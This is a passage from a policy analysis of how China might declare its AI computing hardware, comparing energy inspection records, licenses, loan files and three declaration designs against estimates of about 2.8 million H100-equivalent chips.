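or 9.3 megawatts of continuous use. This is close to the size at which satellites reliably find data centers, so the reviews would add information about visible sites but reveal few that satellites miss.

Energy inspections cover smaller sites. In 2026, Shanghai's economy and information technology commission ordered inspections that include computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks (上海市经济信息化委 2026). At 2.5 kilowatts a rack, that threshold is 2 megawatts. The order implements a national notice from MIIT, so other provinces may have similar inspection lists.

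| Record | What it covers | H100e at the threshold | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial energy review | Projects above about 9.3 MW | 4,400–9,300 | Chips the owner installed later |
| Shanghai energy inspections | Sites above about 2 MW | 950–2,000 | Chip types and owners |
| Telecom license | Companies that sell computing services | No size limit | Clusters for a company's own use |
| H200 import permits | Legal H200 imports | No size limit | All other chips |
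| Bank loans | Projects that borrow | No size limit | Projects that companies pay for themselves |

The ranges in the table assume between 1 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, the higher figure being that of Huawei's data center in Horinger.

License records can miss the private training clusters that matter most, because a company generally does not need a license for a data center it uses only for its own business. Mondaq also notes that some AI centers sell compute without a license, describing it as testing or internal sharing, and apply for one later.

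Loan files might be more informative, because lenders want to know what equipment secures their loans. The disputed Qingyang documents described the servers, the price and the supposed tenant. Economic Information Daily reports that Bank of China and its partners plan to provide at least 300 billion yuan to the computing industry by 2030 and to support at least 100 major AI data center projects. The biggest private companies can often pay for chips from their own profits, so the government would need direct reports from them instead.

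Grid companies could help with all of these sites because they know how much power each large customer has ordered and how much it uses, though not which chips the power runs.

### Three designs for a declaration

China could submit only the network's data, add reports from named companies, or build an inventory from chip supply and use the network to check it. The table applies each design to ChinaTalk's estimates for the end of 2025, assuming that everyone required to report does so honestly.

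| Design | H100e declared | Share of 2.8 million | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.16 million | 41% | Chips abroad and unmonitored private clusters |
| Network plus company reports | 2.3–2.4 million | 81–86% | Small private owners and many smuggled chips |
| Supply inventory, with the network as a check | 1.4 million; 2.4 million with chips abroad | 49%; 85% | Smuggled chips |

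A declaration based only on the national network would be the quickest to make, because China could send an existing list of facilities and their compute. Other governments could start by asking about known sites missing from the list. However, the declaration would leave out about 1.6 million H100e and would not include the chip models.

The government would name the five large technology companies, the telecom operators, the main cloud suppliers and the leading model developers as reporting companies. Each would list the chips it owned in China, by model and site, and those it used abroad. The estimate in the table assumes that the platform already monitors 72 percent of the five technology companies' mainland chips, so their reports would add the other 28 percent, or between 90,000 and 220,000 H100e. It also assumes that the named companies account for all chips used abroad, which is optimistic.

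The network would help find contradictions. If Alibaba and China Telecom both listed the cluster they share in Shaoguan, their combined reports would exceed what the platform recorded at the site. If neither listed it, the platform would show compute that nobody had declared.

A fixed list of companies would still miss owners that nobody thought to name, such as the drone distributor in Qingyang, and it would go out of date as new cloud companies appeared. Requiring model developers to name everyone they rent from would help.

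The supply inventory would begin with factories and import records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar system worldwide, in which chipmakers report their production, specifications and sales to an international body. Inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, shipping documents and the purchases of large users. In China, Huawei, the other chipmakers and importers would have to report. Foreign suppliers and host governments would have to provide records for chips abroad.

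Officials would then assign each chip to a site and compare each site's total computing power with the network's data. If records listed 10,000 H20s in a building, the platform should show about 1,480 PFLOPS there at FP16. A reading of 5,000 PFLOPS would suggest that the building held other chips or that its operator had inflated the figure, so inspectors would know to inspect that building.

This design would take longer than company reports and require more of Beijing, because factory records could show Washington where Huawei's supply chain was weakest. But it would make some omissions detectable. If a company left 20,000 Ascend chips out of its report, company reports alone might never reveal the omission, but Huawei's sales records would show 20,000 chips without a location. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that if new chips were tracked reliably, inspectors would need to search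 for hidden ones only at the start of an agreement.

China could reasonably start with company reports and move to a supply inventory as records improved. Neither would solve the problem of smuggled chips, which have no Chinese factory record and often no honest import record. If owners declared none of them, the missing chips would be enough for 15 to 22 clusters of the size the example run needs.
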